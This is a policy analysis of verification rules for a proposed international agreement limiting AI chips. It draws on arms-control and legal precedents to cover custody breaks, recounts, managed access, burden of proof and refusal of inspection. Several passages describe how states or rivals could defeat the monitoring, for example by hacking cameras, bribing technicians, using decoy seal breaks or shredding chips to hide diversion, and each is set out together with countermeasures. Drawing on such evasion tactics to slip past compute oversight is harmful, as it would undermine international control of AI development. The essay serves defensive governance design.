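An abstention helps the inspection under the chemical weapons rule but hurts it under the test ban rule. This difference could decide whether an inspection goes ahead after a custody break, because many governments would rather abstain than take sides between a powerful host and its accuser. In addition, the chemical weapons council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The test ban rule has not been tried either, because that treaty is not yet in force.

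Under the MIRI draft, the council calls inspections by consensus, so either of its two founding members, the United States and China, can veto an inspection of itself. If the broken seal is in China and the United States asks to inspect a nearby warehouse, China can block the inspection by withholding its agreement. This would not break the 24-hour access rule, because the 24 hours start when the council calls the inspection. A host outside the council would need only one friendly member to block the inspection.

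The chemical and test ban treaties avoid this by barring both the requesting state and the host from voting. That doesn't work in a council of two, because nobody would be left to vote. Every inspection would go ahead under the chemical treaty's rule, and none would under the test ban treaty's. A drafter would need either a larger council or a rule that an inspection proceeds unless every member agrees to stop it.

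If inspections proceeded unless every member objected, a council member could always get an inspection it requested, and might use this power to harass a competitor. The MIRI draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory would limit such harassment. The test ban treaty allows its council to penalize a state for an abusive request by making it pay for the preparations, or by suspending its right to request inspections or sit on the council.

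Still, there is a political case for the veto. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. Their proposal also has both countries run their own intelligence-based verification, which would continue if the council blocked an inspection. But 512 chips are hard to find from outside, so a veto over searches is a serious weakness, and extending it to the recount of the damaged bay would be worse.

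### Recounts without an accusation

A treaty could protect the recount by making it automatic. If a recorded break left the location or identity of chips uncertain, the host would have to admit inspectors, even if no other state requested it and no vote was held.

An automatic recount is fast, but its more important advantage may be that nobody has to accuse anybody. In an oral history published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a speaker recalls that in 1993 the IAEA's secretariat chose to take its case for inspecting North Korea to the Board because it wanted political support. An inspectorate that needs such support before each recount will probably ask for few recounts. Bailey, in *Challenge Inspections*, described IAEA work on approaches that would not have to rely on "adversarial special inspections". An automatic recount would go further. Inspectors would visit any country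 whose camera had failed, ally or rival, under the same rule, so a visit would not imply suspicion of either.

The inspectorate could not afford to recount the chips after every camera failure, so the duty to recount should apply only to breaks that end continuity of knowledge. The same test decides whether a report needs a site visit.

Deliberate abuse is harder to deal with. A rival that wants inspectors inside a competitor's data centre could hack the monitoring system or bribe a technician to cut a cable. A host could also break seals at several small sites to keep the inspectors busy while it emptied a large one. Limiting the recount to the affected bay reduces what a rival could gain. The chemical convention's rule that no inspector may come from the requesting or inspected state would also help, though a drafter would have to extend it to the host's obvious rivals. The inspectorate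 could counter decoys by visiting the largest stocks first and using remote cameras to watch the exits of the others.

Some governments will object to giving up any discretion, even though they would be admitting inspectors only to a place they had already declared, to count objects they had already listed. Together, these arguments support an automatic recount of the affected bay, with a vote required only for searches elsewhere.

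Under the MIRI draft, council members can veto the inspectorate's decisions, so a host on the council could still block any recount that depended on one. The agreement itself should therefore require the host to admit inspectors. Recounts should not count towards the cap of 20 challenge inspections, which repeated camera failures could exhaust in a few months. The draft already provides for lists of approved inspectors, and requiring the host to settle its list in advance would prevent it from rejecting a team on arrival.

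### Managed access

A host may have good reasons to keep inspectors out of parts of a data centre. Its servers may hold the weights of a commercial model, which a competitor could copy and use at once, or they may be used for military work. Under managed access, the two sides agree on limits that protect these secrets while still letting the inspectors do their job.

The chemical convention lists measures the host may take, such as removing sensitive papers, logging off computers, shrouding equipment and restricting sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. The host may also ask inspectors to enter only a given number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random. A chip agreement cannot copy this list unchanged, because the list allows the host to shroud "computer or electronic systems", which chip inspectors need to see.

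The restriction on chemical analysis is more promising. An identity check could likewise record and report only whether a chip matches the register. Model weights do not stay in a chip's working memory when the power is off, so chips in a sealed store should contain none. In a running data centre, the host could move its work elsewhere and shut down the affected servers before anyone opened them. It should first save any logs that would be lost at shutdown, since these may show what the chips did during the gap.

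Whatever the host covers up, the inspectors must still see:

- the chips in the bay, or a random sample that the inspectors choose, closely enough to check their identity
- the broken seal, the door and any other way out of the bay
- the door-access, power and repair records for the missing days

Inspectors do not need the weights, training data or customer names. The host could black out what a military server was working on, but not when somebody removed the server.

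Confidentiality rules alone would not do much to reassure a host under the MIRI draft. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the inspectorate must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering. A Chinese secret that an inspector wrote down could therefore reach Washington, and an American one could reach Beijing. INFCIRC/153 is stricter, as it generally bars the IAEA from passing such information to any state, with an exception for what its Board needs. A chip agreement should either adopt that rule or keep inspectors from ever seeing such secrets.

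INFCIRC/153 allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards while using it for a military purpose that its commitments permit. A similar exemption for chips would be dangerous, because hardware used for permitted military work can also do forbidden training. A host with a gap in its records could declare afterwards that the missing chips had been in military use.

If the host limits access, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern by other means, such as lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use the limits to conceal a violation. If no foreigner may enter a hall, the host's own staff could move the racks to a neutral room while cameras tracked them continuously.

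Such alternatives can weaken the result, and the inspectors should say by how much. The chemical convention requires them to assess how much access they had and whether it was enough for their task. If a host let them check only 87 of the 512 chips, chosen at random, and all 87 matched, their statement should list the other 425 as doubtful. It should also say that the sample had at least a 95 per cent chance of including a swapped chip if 16 or more had been swapped.

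## Who has to prove what

In the earlier example, the recount of the damaged bay left 496 chips matched, 4 missing and 12 doubtful. The recount does not show where the four missing chips went, or how the 496 matched chips were used during the nine days without footage. The council may have to decide even if nobody ever finds out, so the agreement needs rules for deciding on incomplete evidence.

### Four legal devices

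The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays unproven. If nobody can discover where the four missing chips went, the council rules against the host when the host bears the burden, and rejects the accusation of diversion when the accusing state bears it.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a gate log records an unscheduled lorry leaving the site on the fourth night of the gap. This might persuade the council that someone probably took the chips, but it would leave reasonable doubt, because the lorry may have carried old furniture.

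A presumption requires the council to treat one fact as established once someone has shown another. For example, an agreement might require the council to presume that a registered chip has been removed if the host cannot produce it within 10 days, unless the host proves otherwise. Drafters could also attach a presumption to other events, such as a refusal to admit inspectors.

The council decides whether to draw an adverse inference. If the host has the door-access log for the nine days and won't hand it over, the council may conclude that the log would damage the host's case, or it may accept that the host is protecting an unrelated secret.

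### The duty to account

All four devices help the council decide whether someone diverted the chips. A drafter can instead impose a duty to account, which is easier for the council to judge. The host must then show where each registered chip is or what became of it, and failing to do so is itself the breach. Similarly, a bank cashier whose till is £500 short must answer for the shortage, whether or not anybody can prove theft.

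Suppose that over a decade hosts fail to explain 20 custody breaks, and that one of the 20 hid a diversion (both figures are illustrative). If the burden of proof were reversed, so that hosts had to disprove diversion, the council would make 20 findings of diversion, and 19 would be wrong. Under a duty to account, the council would instead find in all 20 cases that the host had not accounted for its chips, which would be correct. The 19 false findings of diversion could be very dangerous, since the MIRI draft allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

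The MIRI draft's rule on broken chips and paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 are partial precedents. Paragraph 19 lets the IAEA Board act when it cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. A chip agreement would also have to define what counts as an adequate account, or a hostile council could reject every explanation. The host could account for each chip by producing it, showing an approved transfer or proving its destruction.

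### What international courts require

International courts start from the rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The WTO's Appellate Body gave the usual reason in 1997, in a dispute over American limits on imports of wool shirts and blouses from India. It said it was hard to see how any system of judicial settlement could work if asserting a claim could be enough to prove it.

The same ruling explains how the burden of producing evidence can shift between the sides. India first had to present enough evidence to raise a presumption that the American limits broke the rules, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The United States then had to rebut the presumption or lose. The Appellate Body added that the amount of evidence needed would vary by case. *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement* (Barcelo, 2008) called this terminology "disturbingly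 ambiguous" and warned that a future panel might read it as demanding overwhelming proof. A chip agreement can avoid the problem by stating exactly what the complaining side must show, such as a broken seal and a registered chip that inspectors could not find.

The harder problem is that the evidence may lie entirely inside the host's territory. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered who was responsible after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he saw men load mines onto two minesweepers that left port about four days before the explosions. The court found this insufficient because "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State" required more certainty. It might also find a technician's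 account of seeing workers load chips onto a lorry insufficient to prove a charge against the host.

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court held that Albania's control of its waters was not enough on its own to presume this or to shift the burden of proof. But exclusive control often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

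On that basis Britain won by 11 votes to 5. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait. The court's experts estimated that laying the mines took at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. In a test on a moonless night, the experts could clearly see and hear a blacked-out ship sail past an Albanian look-out post. Albania had also protested against British minesweeping without mentioning the minefield, and had opened no inquiry. Judge Zoričić dissented, partly because nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like at the time.

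Inspectors could run a similar experiment after a custody break. If the 512 chips sit eight to a server, a thief would have to move 64 servers past the guard post. The inspectors could time how long that takes and ask whether the guards on duty could have missed it.

Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no adverse inference, relying instead on what the ships had done. If drafters want the council to be able to draw inferences from a withheld log, the agreement should say so. The court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines without consent, although Britain said it needed to secure the evidence before someone removed it. An accuser therefore cannot count on a right to collect its own proof, which strengthens the case for making the host produce some of it.

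The closest judicial parallel to a custody break is *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), in which Guinea complained that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had held a Guinean citizen continuously for 66 days. Congo said it had released him after two days and rearrested him about two months later. Documents in the file recorded his imprisonment on 5 November 1995 and his release on 10 January 1996. Congo could produce nothing to show that he had been free in between, and the court did not believe its account.

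The court said that a claimant generally cannot be required to prove a negative, such as that officials never followed a procedure. A public authority that did follow the procedure can usually produce documents to show it. But the court warned against assuming that an authority didn't follow the procedure whenever documents are missing, since some duties don't normally produce paperwork and records disappear with time. In its 2012 compensation judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, the court again applied the burden rule flexibly because Congo might be better placed to establish certain facts.

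*Diallo* gives a chip accuser only limited help. Congo lost because it could not prove its claim that something had changed between two records. If inspectors matched 496 chips before the gap and again after it, the accuser is in Congo's position, because it is claiming that the chips left and came back. The broken seal makes that claim more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Should the host bear the whole burden?

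The argument for making the host prove everything is that the host controls the site, holds the records, and can prove the facts most easily. These premises usually hold for a sealed store, but each has exceptions.

The host controls who enters the building, and it can license or dismiss the guards. If its own technician broke the seal, it should have to explain why. But if the failed camera belonged to the inspectorate, the host's staff may have had no right to open the casing. The host can still account for who entered, but the inspectorate should have to explain why its camera stopped. Otherwise the inspectorate could neglect its equipment and hosts would be held responsible for the failures. A rival state would also have a stronger motive for sabotage, because cutting one cable could put the host in breach.

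The premise about records has a similar weakness. Footage from an inspectorate camera may go straight to the inspectorate, leaving the host without a copy. The host should still have door logs, power readings and staff rosters, unless these have been lost. A host that wiped its logs after discovering the break deserves no sympathy, but one that lost them in a fire might be unable to prove a true account. Drafters can reduce this risk by specifying which records the host must keep and for how long, and by requiring a copy at another site. A missing log is then usually itself a breach, and the council need not guess what was in it.

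The difficulty of proof depends on the fact in question. The strongest part of the argument is that the host can show a chip is present simply by letting inspectors examine it, whereas an accuser trying to find 512 chips from outside might search for months.

But proving that the chips did no forbidden work is much harder. At 700 watts each, 512 chips running for nine days would use about 77 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the bay's meter shows almost no consumption, they did not run there. But the meter would show the same if the bay were empty, so the host would still have to prove that the chips had not been running in another building. An accuser with satellite images or intercepted messages may know more about where the chips were than an innocent host.

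The host should therefore have to account for its chips and hand over the listed records, but it should not have to disprove every use an accuser can imagine. The case of Iraq shows the danger of ignoring that limit.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, supervised by a new international inspectorate, UNSCOM. Iraq secretly kept some of these weapons, including about two-thirds of its operational missiles. According to Iraqi officials, the head of the country's weapons industries ordered the destruction of the weapons it had kept in July, without inspectors present. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, records Iraq's explanation that these items would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process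 with UNSCOM".

The secret destruction added years to the process. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents, so inspectors had to estimate what it had made and subtract what they could confirm it had used or destroyed. They called the difference the material balance. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, UNSCOM could not account for 550 munitions filled with mustard agent and some 16,000 empty ones, primarily because of the secret destruction. The balance also included around 4,000 tons of chemicals for making weapons.

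Iraq's conduct made its account hard to believe. It hid its biological programme until 1995, when it admitted producing agents but at first denied having put them in weapons. Later it declared filling 5 missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a senior official then reversed the two figures, contradicting three years of statements by the people who had done the work.

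Inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded the following year that most of the country's forbidden programmes were gone but that important issues remained. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution demanding a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration". Iraq submitted more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information in them about the forbidden weapons. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that inspectors needed credible accounts of the missing items, "or the proscribed items, if they exist".

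In March 2003, two weeks before the American-led invasion, UNMOVIC sorted about 100 unresolved questions into 29 groups and listed what Iraq could do about each. Anthrax was among the most serious. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres and had destroyed the remainder in 1991 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. Inspectors had found live anthrax at the disposal site but could not establish how much Iraq had poured away, or when. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared, most likely all anthrax. It reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist. This was an inference from evidence rather than a legal presumption, but it left Iraq to prove that the anthrax was gone.

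The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that the country's weapons capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". It found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles, and no stockpiles of biological agent. The group also reported that when Iraq disclosed its biological programme in 1995, those involved chose not to reveal where they had moved and destroyed bulk agent, which may explain why Iraq's account of its anthrax had looked false. UNMOVIC was therefore right to doubt that account, but the false account was not evidence that the anthrax still existed.

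Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported. According to RFE/RL, he judged that Iraq had retained no stocks but could not definitively answer some questions about them. Investigators with access to captured officials and free movement around the country could not fully prove that no stocks remained, so no host could be expected to provide that level of proof.

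Iraq had lied for years, and it broke the Security Council's terms by destroying weapons without supervision. The unanswered questions did not cause the war by themselves, since American intelligence agencies had also wrongly concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. But a duty to account would have fitted the facts well, because it would have allowed a correct finding that Iraq had failed to account for its weapons, without a false finding that it still had them.

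The IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues in Iraq as of December 1998, although it cautioned that it could not be absolutely certain that Iraq was hiding nothing. Nuclear programmes differ from chemical ones, which limits the comparison with the chemical inspections there, but the IAEA's experience suggests that an inspectorate can acknowledge some remaining doubt without keeping a case open indefinitely.

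### Chips scrapped without witnesses

A data centre could easily repeat Iraq's mistake on a small scale. Suppose an operator sends 300 failed chips to a recycler without telling the inspectorate, and the recycler shreds them. Two years later, inspectors find 300 chips on the register that nobody can produce. The operator has only an invoice for a few pallets of scrap, which doesn't list serial numbers.

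Physical remains would help, but they may not show how many chips were destroyed. In Iraq, UNSCOM recovered three intact biological bomb bodies and fragments of 20 others, which confirmed that Iraq had destroyed bombs at the site but not how many. If inspectors can read the markings on 40 shredded chips, the host has accounted for those 40 and must still account for the other 260. The invoice makes an innocent explanation more likely, though a thief could have shredded 40 dead chips to hide the theft of 260 good ones.

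The agreement should forbid scrapping a registered chip until an inspector has recorded its serial number, in person or by video. The host should keep the remains until the inspectorate releases them. This would cost little and would prevent a dispute that could last for years. A missing chip can keep working for years, whereas UNMOVIC noted that any botulinum toxin left over from 1991 would have lost its potency by 2003.

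If a host breaks the rule, it should still be able to offer other evidence, such as recycling records or interviews with staff. The inspectorate should list at the outset what evidence it would accept. The Security Council required UNMOVIC to define Iraq's remaining tasks clearly and precisely, which UNMOVIC understood as protection against "moving of the goalposts". The list should leave room for other credible evidence, since it can't anticipate every kind. If no proof is available, extra monitoring may restore some confidence, as UNMOVIC suggested.

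### Dividing the burden into stages

A workable agreement could ask three questions in order and give each a different burden. The standards in this table are drafting suggestions.

| Question | Who must prove it | Standard of proof | Result if unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a custody break end continuity of knowledge? | Inspectorate | More likely than not | The host has nothing further to explain |
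| Where are the registered chips, or what became of them? | Host | More likely than not, for each chip | The host has failed to account for those chips |
| Did someone divert them? | The accuser | No room for reasonable doubt | No finding of diversion |

In the example, the inspectorate would first show that the bay's seal was broken and that nine days of footage were missing. If the inspectorate owned the camera, it would also have to hand over the maintenance records and explain what went wrong. A fault in that camera would clear the host of blame for the lost footage, but the host would still have to account for the chips.

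The host would then have to explain the four missing chips and help inspectors identify the 12 doubtful ones. Suppose it finds two of the missing chips in a repair workshop, and a closer reading of the serial numbers settles all 12 doubtful cases. The host has still failed to account for two chips. For the 510 chips that inspectors have matched, it would only have to hand over the records listed in the agreement.

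If another state claims that the host used those 510 chips for forbidden training during the gap, that state has to prove it. The accusing state could rely on circumstantial evidence, as in *Corfu Channel*, because the host controls the site. The host's failure to account for two chips could be part of that evidence, but it should never be enough alone. The inspectorate would have to meet the same standard if it made the accusation.

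A cheating host might exploit this arrangement by removing all 512 chips, claiming not to know where they went, and accepting the penalty for failing to account for them, knowing that nobody could prove diversion. The penalty must therefore grow with the number of missing chips. One option is to treat missing chips as still working and make the host switch off an equal number elsewhere, under seal, until it can account for them. The host would then gain no computing capacity by losing 512 chips, although it could still benefit from using them in secret.

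The switch-off should begin as soon as the host fails to account for the chips, without waiting for proof of diversion. Proving diversion beyond reasonable doubt could easily take longer than 512 chips would need to complete a forbidden training run.

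## What follows if the host refuses re-verification

Dividing the burden of proof into stages works only if inspectors can recount the chips. Suppose the host in the broken-seal case refuses to let the inspectors in. They then can't determine whether any of the 512 registered chips are missing, and can report only that no outsider has seen the chips since the cameras failed. Unless the agreement attaches a serious consequence to refusal, a host with something to hide will refuse inspection rather than risk being caught.

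### What counts as a refusal

Few governments will refuse outright. More often, visas will be delayed, the only person with the key will be on leave, or the host will agree to open the bay only after a rival state opens one of its own. The definition of refusal should therefore depend on the access inspectors got, regardless of what the host said. A workable definition is that the host has refused if, by the deadline, inspectors have not had the access listed in the agreement and the reason was within the host's control.

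Treating a missed access deadline as refusal covers delay without anyone having to prove bad faith. If the deadline is 27 hours, as it is for most declared chemical sites, a host that grants access on the fourth day has refused for almost three days, and the consequences should apply for that period.

Partial access is harder to judge, because managed access lets the host hide unrelated secrets. Covering a server's network cables is not a refusal if inspectors can still read the serial numbers. If the host opens the bay but withholds the door-access log, it has refused access to the log. The host should be treated as refusing only what it withheld, so if it lets inspectors check 256 of the 512 chips, only the other 256 remain unverified.

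Setting conditions can also amount to refusal. A host might insist on choosing the sample itself, on keeping the inspectors' notes, or on relief from sanctions before anyone enters. A condition counts as refusal if the agreement doesn't entitle the host to it. The same test should protect the host. If inspectors ask to see a company's model weights, which they don't need for a recount, the host can decline without this counting as a refusal of re-verification.

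If a private operator locks out the inspectors, the host is responsible, because it can send the police. A host that could not open the site because of a flood has not refused, but a claim that war makes the visit impossible needs separate rules.

### Complying first and objecting later

A host may sincerely believe that the inspectors have broken the rules, for instance because one of them is not on the approved list. Anti-doping arbitrators faced a similar dispute over the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. In September 2018, officers came to his home to collect blood and urine. He gave blood but questioned the officers' accreditation and refused to let them take it away. The doping panel of FINA, the international swimming federation, cleared him because the officers had not properly followed the testing protocol. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed.

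The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Sun Yang Is Found Guilty of a Doping Offense* (2020) announced an eight-year ban. The arbitrators treated destroying the sample containers, which ended any chance of a later test, as different from questioning the officers' credentials while leaving them the intact samples. That award did not stand. A Swiss court removed the panel's president, the other two arbitrators stepped down, and a new panel reheard the case. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Decision in the Matter World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Sun Yang* (2021), the new panel found that Sun had acted recklessly in refusing to let the officers take the blood away, and banned him for four years and three months. The South China Morning Post reported that the panel imposed this ban even though it acknowledged that the officers could have carried out the test better.

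Both panels punished him for interfering with the test. Neither found that he had taken a banned substance, and the first noted that tests shortly before and after the visit were negative.

A chip agreement could adopt the same order of events. The host would admit the inspectors under written protest, the inspectorate would seal their results, and an arbitrator would later decide whether the council could use them. But while a blood sample can stay frozen until the dispute is settled, sealing the results of an inspection can't keep a military secret from inspectors who have already seen it. Complying first is reasonable for a bay of chips that are switched off and hold no data. In a running data centre, the host should be able to keep inspectors out of the disputed room until an arbitrator rules, provided that they can immediately seal its doors and watch the exits.

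### Four possible rules

An agreement could attach any of four consequences to a refusal once the inspectorate has recorded it. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Rule | What it means for the 512 chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal breaches the duty to give access, and nothing more | The council draws no conclusion about them | A host that has diverted chips may find the penalty cheap |
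| The council may infer diversion | The council weighs the refusal with other evidence | The host's allies on the council can block the inference |
| Unverified chips count as running at full capacity | The inspectorate charges their computing power to the host | The charge fits some kinds of limit and not others |
| The council must presume diversion until the host disproves it | The host has diverted them unless it proves otherwise | Innocent hosts that refuse face false findings |

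The mildest rule has the best-documented precedent, which comes from the last years of New START. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases.

Russia's refusal developed slowly. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and later could not agree on how to resume them, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts. In August 2022 Russia invoked a provision of the treaty's protocol to prohibit inspections of its facilities, and complained about its inspectors' access to American ones. The United States replied that its sanctions "don't prevent Russian inspectors from conducting treaty inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Russia then called off a November meeting of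 the commission meant to settle such disputes.

In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START because Russia was blocking inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Russia was likely below that limit at the end of 2022, and any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to DefenceTalk's *US Says Russia Not Complying With Last Remaining Nuclear Treaty*, a spokesperson said Russia could return to full compliance by allowing inspections.

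Russia instead announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped sending data on its forces. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and again found Russia in breach of its inspection duties for 2023.

The United States became less certain about Russia's warhead numbers as the refusal went on. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, states that the United States was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern.

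The United States thus treated three questions separately for three years: whether Russia had broken its duty to admit inspectors, whether anyone could verify the warhead count, and whether Russia had too many warheads. A chip council should do the same. But the United States could wait because its satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation, and a few extra warheads would have changed little. Neither is true of the missing bay, since outsiders can hardly detect 512 chips, and those chips can pass the MIRI draft's post-training limit in under a week.

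Because Russia had stopped reporting, the United States began withholding its own data in March 2023 and its own notifications in June. The State Department described both steps as lawful countermeasures. If two chip powers retaliated in the same way, a refusal to open one bay would soon leave both countries' stockpiles unmonitored. Any retaliation a chip agreement allows should therefore leave seals, cameras and recounts in place.

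New START has since expired. When President Putin offered to keep to its limits anyway, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, dismissed the offer, citing Russia's years of violations. Other governments and their advisers will draw an inference from a refusal even where the law provides for none.

### How much a refusal proves

Whether they are right to do so depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Consider 1,000 custody breaks, 50 of which involve a diversion. Suppose 80 per cent of the hosts that diverted chips refuse a recount, and 20 per cent of honest hosts do too. These figures are illustrative, since no chip agreement has produced data.

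Forty of the 50 diverters refuse, as do 190 of the 950 honest hosts, so diverters account for 40 of the 230 refusals. A refusal therefore more than triples the probability that a host is a diverter, from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, but a council that inferred diversion from every refusal would be wrong in about five cases out of six.

Now suppose that the inspectorate offers managed access, and only 2 per cent of honest hosts still refuse. That leaves 19 honest refusals and, if no diverter changes its mind, 40 dishonest ones. The chance of diversion after a refusal rises to about 68 per cent, because managed access has removed most of the innocent reasons for refusing.

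If the host refuses ordinary access, the inspectorate should offer an alternative before the council draws any conclusion. The host's own staff would carry the racks to a neutral room under continuous camera surveillance. The council can infer little from the first refusal, but it has much better grounds for suspicion if the host refuses this offer too.

The offer must not be too generous, however. A host missing 4 of its 512 chips has about a 47 per cent chance of passing a random check of 87, and might accept the check on those odds. If half of the 40 refusing diverters did so, 20 diverters and 19 honest hosts would still refuse, and the diverters' share of refusals would fall from 68 per cent to 51. Honest hosts need ways to protect their secrets that still let inspectors check every chip.

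Even 68 per cent is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard suggested earlier for a finding of diversion. If that standard meant 95 per cent certainty, a refusal alone would meet it only if no more than 2 of the 950 honest hosts refused. A refusal can therefore support a finding of diversion but should never be enough on its own.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 5 per cent. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a study of arms control verification, points out that a more reliable system gives inspectors better reason to trust suspicious evidence but also makes it less likely that anyone has cheated. If good monitoring had deterred most diversions, so that only 1 per cent of custody breaks hid one, the chance of diversion after a refusal of managed access would be 29 per cent instead of 68. A council that trusts its seals and cameras should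 therefore be slower to conclude that chips were diverted when one of them fails.

### Why an honest host might refuse

A well-known argument in economics suggests that honest hosts should hardly ever refuse. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume that whatever he conceals is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result in 1981, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025).

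Suppose five hosts are missing 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 chips, and the council assumes that any host that refuses re-verification is missing the average number for refusers. If all five refuse, the average is 200. The hosts missing 0 and 100 look worse than they are, so they accept re-verification. The average for the other three is now 300, so the host missing 200 accepts too. The remaining two average 350, so the host missing 300 does the same. Only the host missing 400 still refuses, and everyone then knows how many chips it is missing. Economists call this process unravelling.

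Two of Milgrom's conditions fit a recount well. The host can't misreport if inspectors do the counting, and a refusal can't go unnoticed. But disclosure can harm a host with real secrets. Suppose there is a sixth host that has all its chips but shares the building with a military project that it will not expose under any circumstances. The council knows that such hosts exist but can't tell whether a given host is one of them. If this host refuses along with the two that are missing 300 and 400 chips, the refusers are missing an average of 233. The host missing 300 now looks better if it refuses than it would after a recount, so it refuses. Managed access removes this advantage by giving the honest host a safe way to comply.

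The Duke University slides list a further assumption, that one side always has the information and the other side knows it does. A host with poor records may not know whether all 512 chips are in the bay. Its officials might refuse a recount because they fear an embarrassing surprise, and managed access would not reassure them.

It also would not help with a host that wants to be suspected. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have secretly built advanced weapons and a big power that is deciding whether to attack it. The small power may refuse inspections even though the model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that inspections cost very little, conditions under which Grossman's argument implies it should accept. If inspectors find no weapons, an opportunistic big power will attack because it is safe to do so.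 If they find weapons, the big power may attack because it concludes that the small power's leader is dangerous enough to pass them to terrorists. The model always has a stable outcome in which the small power never reveals what it has.

In that outcome, armed and unarmed states both refuse, so a refusal is no evidence of which kind a state is. In the example with 1,000 breaks, the chance of diversion would stay at 5 per cent after a refusal. Baliga and Sjöström cited Saddam Hussein, who seems to have deliberately kept others unsure about Iraq's weapons both in the early 1990s, when he had them, and in the late 1990s, when he didn't.

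They also found that demands for inspection can backfire, because a small power that cannot keep others guessing about its weapons has more reason to build real ones. This objection is weaker for a declared chip store. The host accepted inspections when it joined the agreement, and under the MIRI draft suspicion of a secret AI project could bring an airstrike, so bluffing is a poor defence. Still, a council should expect some innocent hosts to refuse out of pride, bluff or bad bookkeeping, and the 2 per cent in the example is probably optimistic.

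### Inference and deterrence

The most severe rule, a presumption of diversion, can rest on two quite different arguments.

One argument for presuming diversion is that hosts that refuse have usually diverted chips. That is false if only 17 per cent of them have. If 68 per cent have, it is true, but 19 of the 59 findings would still be wrong. Nobody will know the real figures when the agreement is drafted, so a rule that obliges the council to presume diversion would write a guess into the treaty. If the rule only allows the inference, the council can consider whether the host offered alternatives, whether it wiped any logs, and whether it had mentioned its military secret before the seal broke.

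The other argument is that a host should not gain by refusing. A host that has sold 300 chips will refuse a recount if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for the sale. The penalty for refusing should therefore be at least as heavy as the penalty for the diversion that a recount might reveal. This argument holds however many refusers are guilty, as long as innocent hosts have a safe way to comply, which is why managed access matters here too.

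Deterrence justifies a heavy penalty for refusal, but not a finding that the host diverted chips. The swimmer Sun Yang was banned for four years without a finding that he had failed a drug test. A chip agreement can likewise impose the same loss of computing power for a refusal as for a diversion, while recording only the refusal.

The MIRI draft provides for military strikes, so the wording of that record could have serious consequences. If a refusal also created a presumption of diversion, and other states took the diversion to mean forbidden training, they could argue for a strike without anyone having found that a chip was missing or had been moved.

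A presumption of diversion may also be impossible to disprove. If the host relents after two months and inspectors find all 512 chips in the bay, the chips could still have spent seven weeks somewhere else. A host that has no way to clear itself has little reason to let inspectors in.

### Counting unverified chips as running

Under the counting rule, the inspectorate assumes that the unverified chips have been computing at an agreed rate since the last good record, and adds the total to the host's account. It can do this without deciding whether the host is guilty. For the missing bay, the total is the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP calculated earlier for nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. It grows with every further day of refusal, so delay counts against the host from the start.

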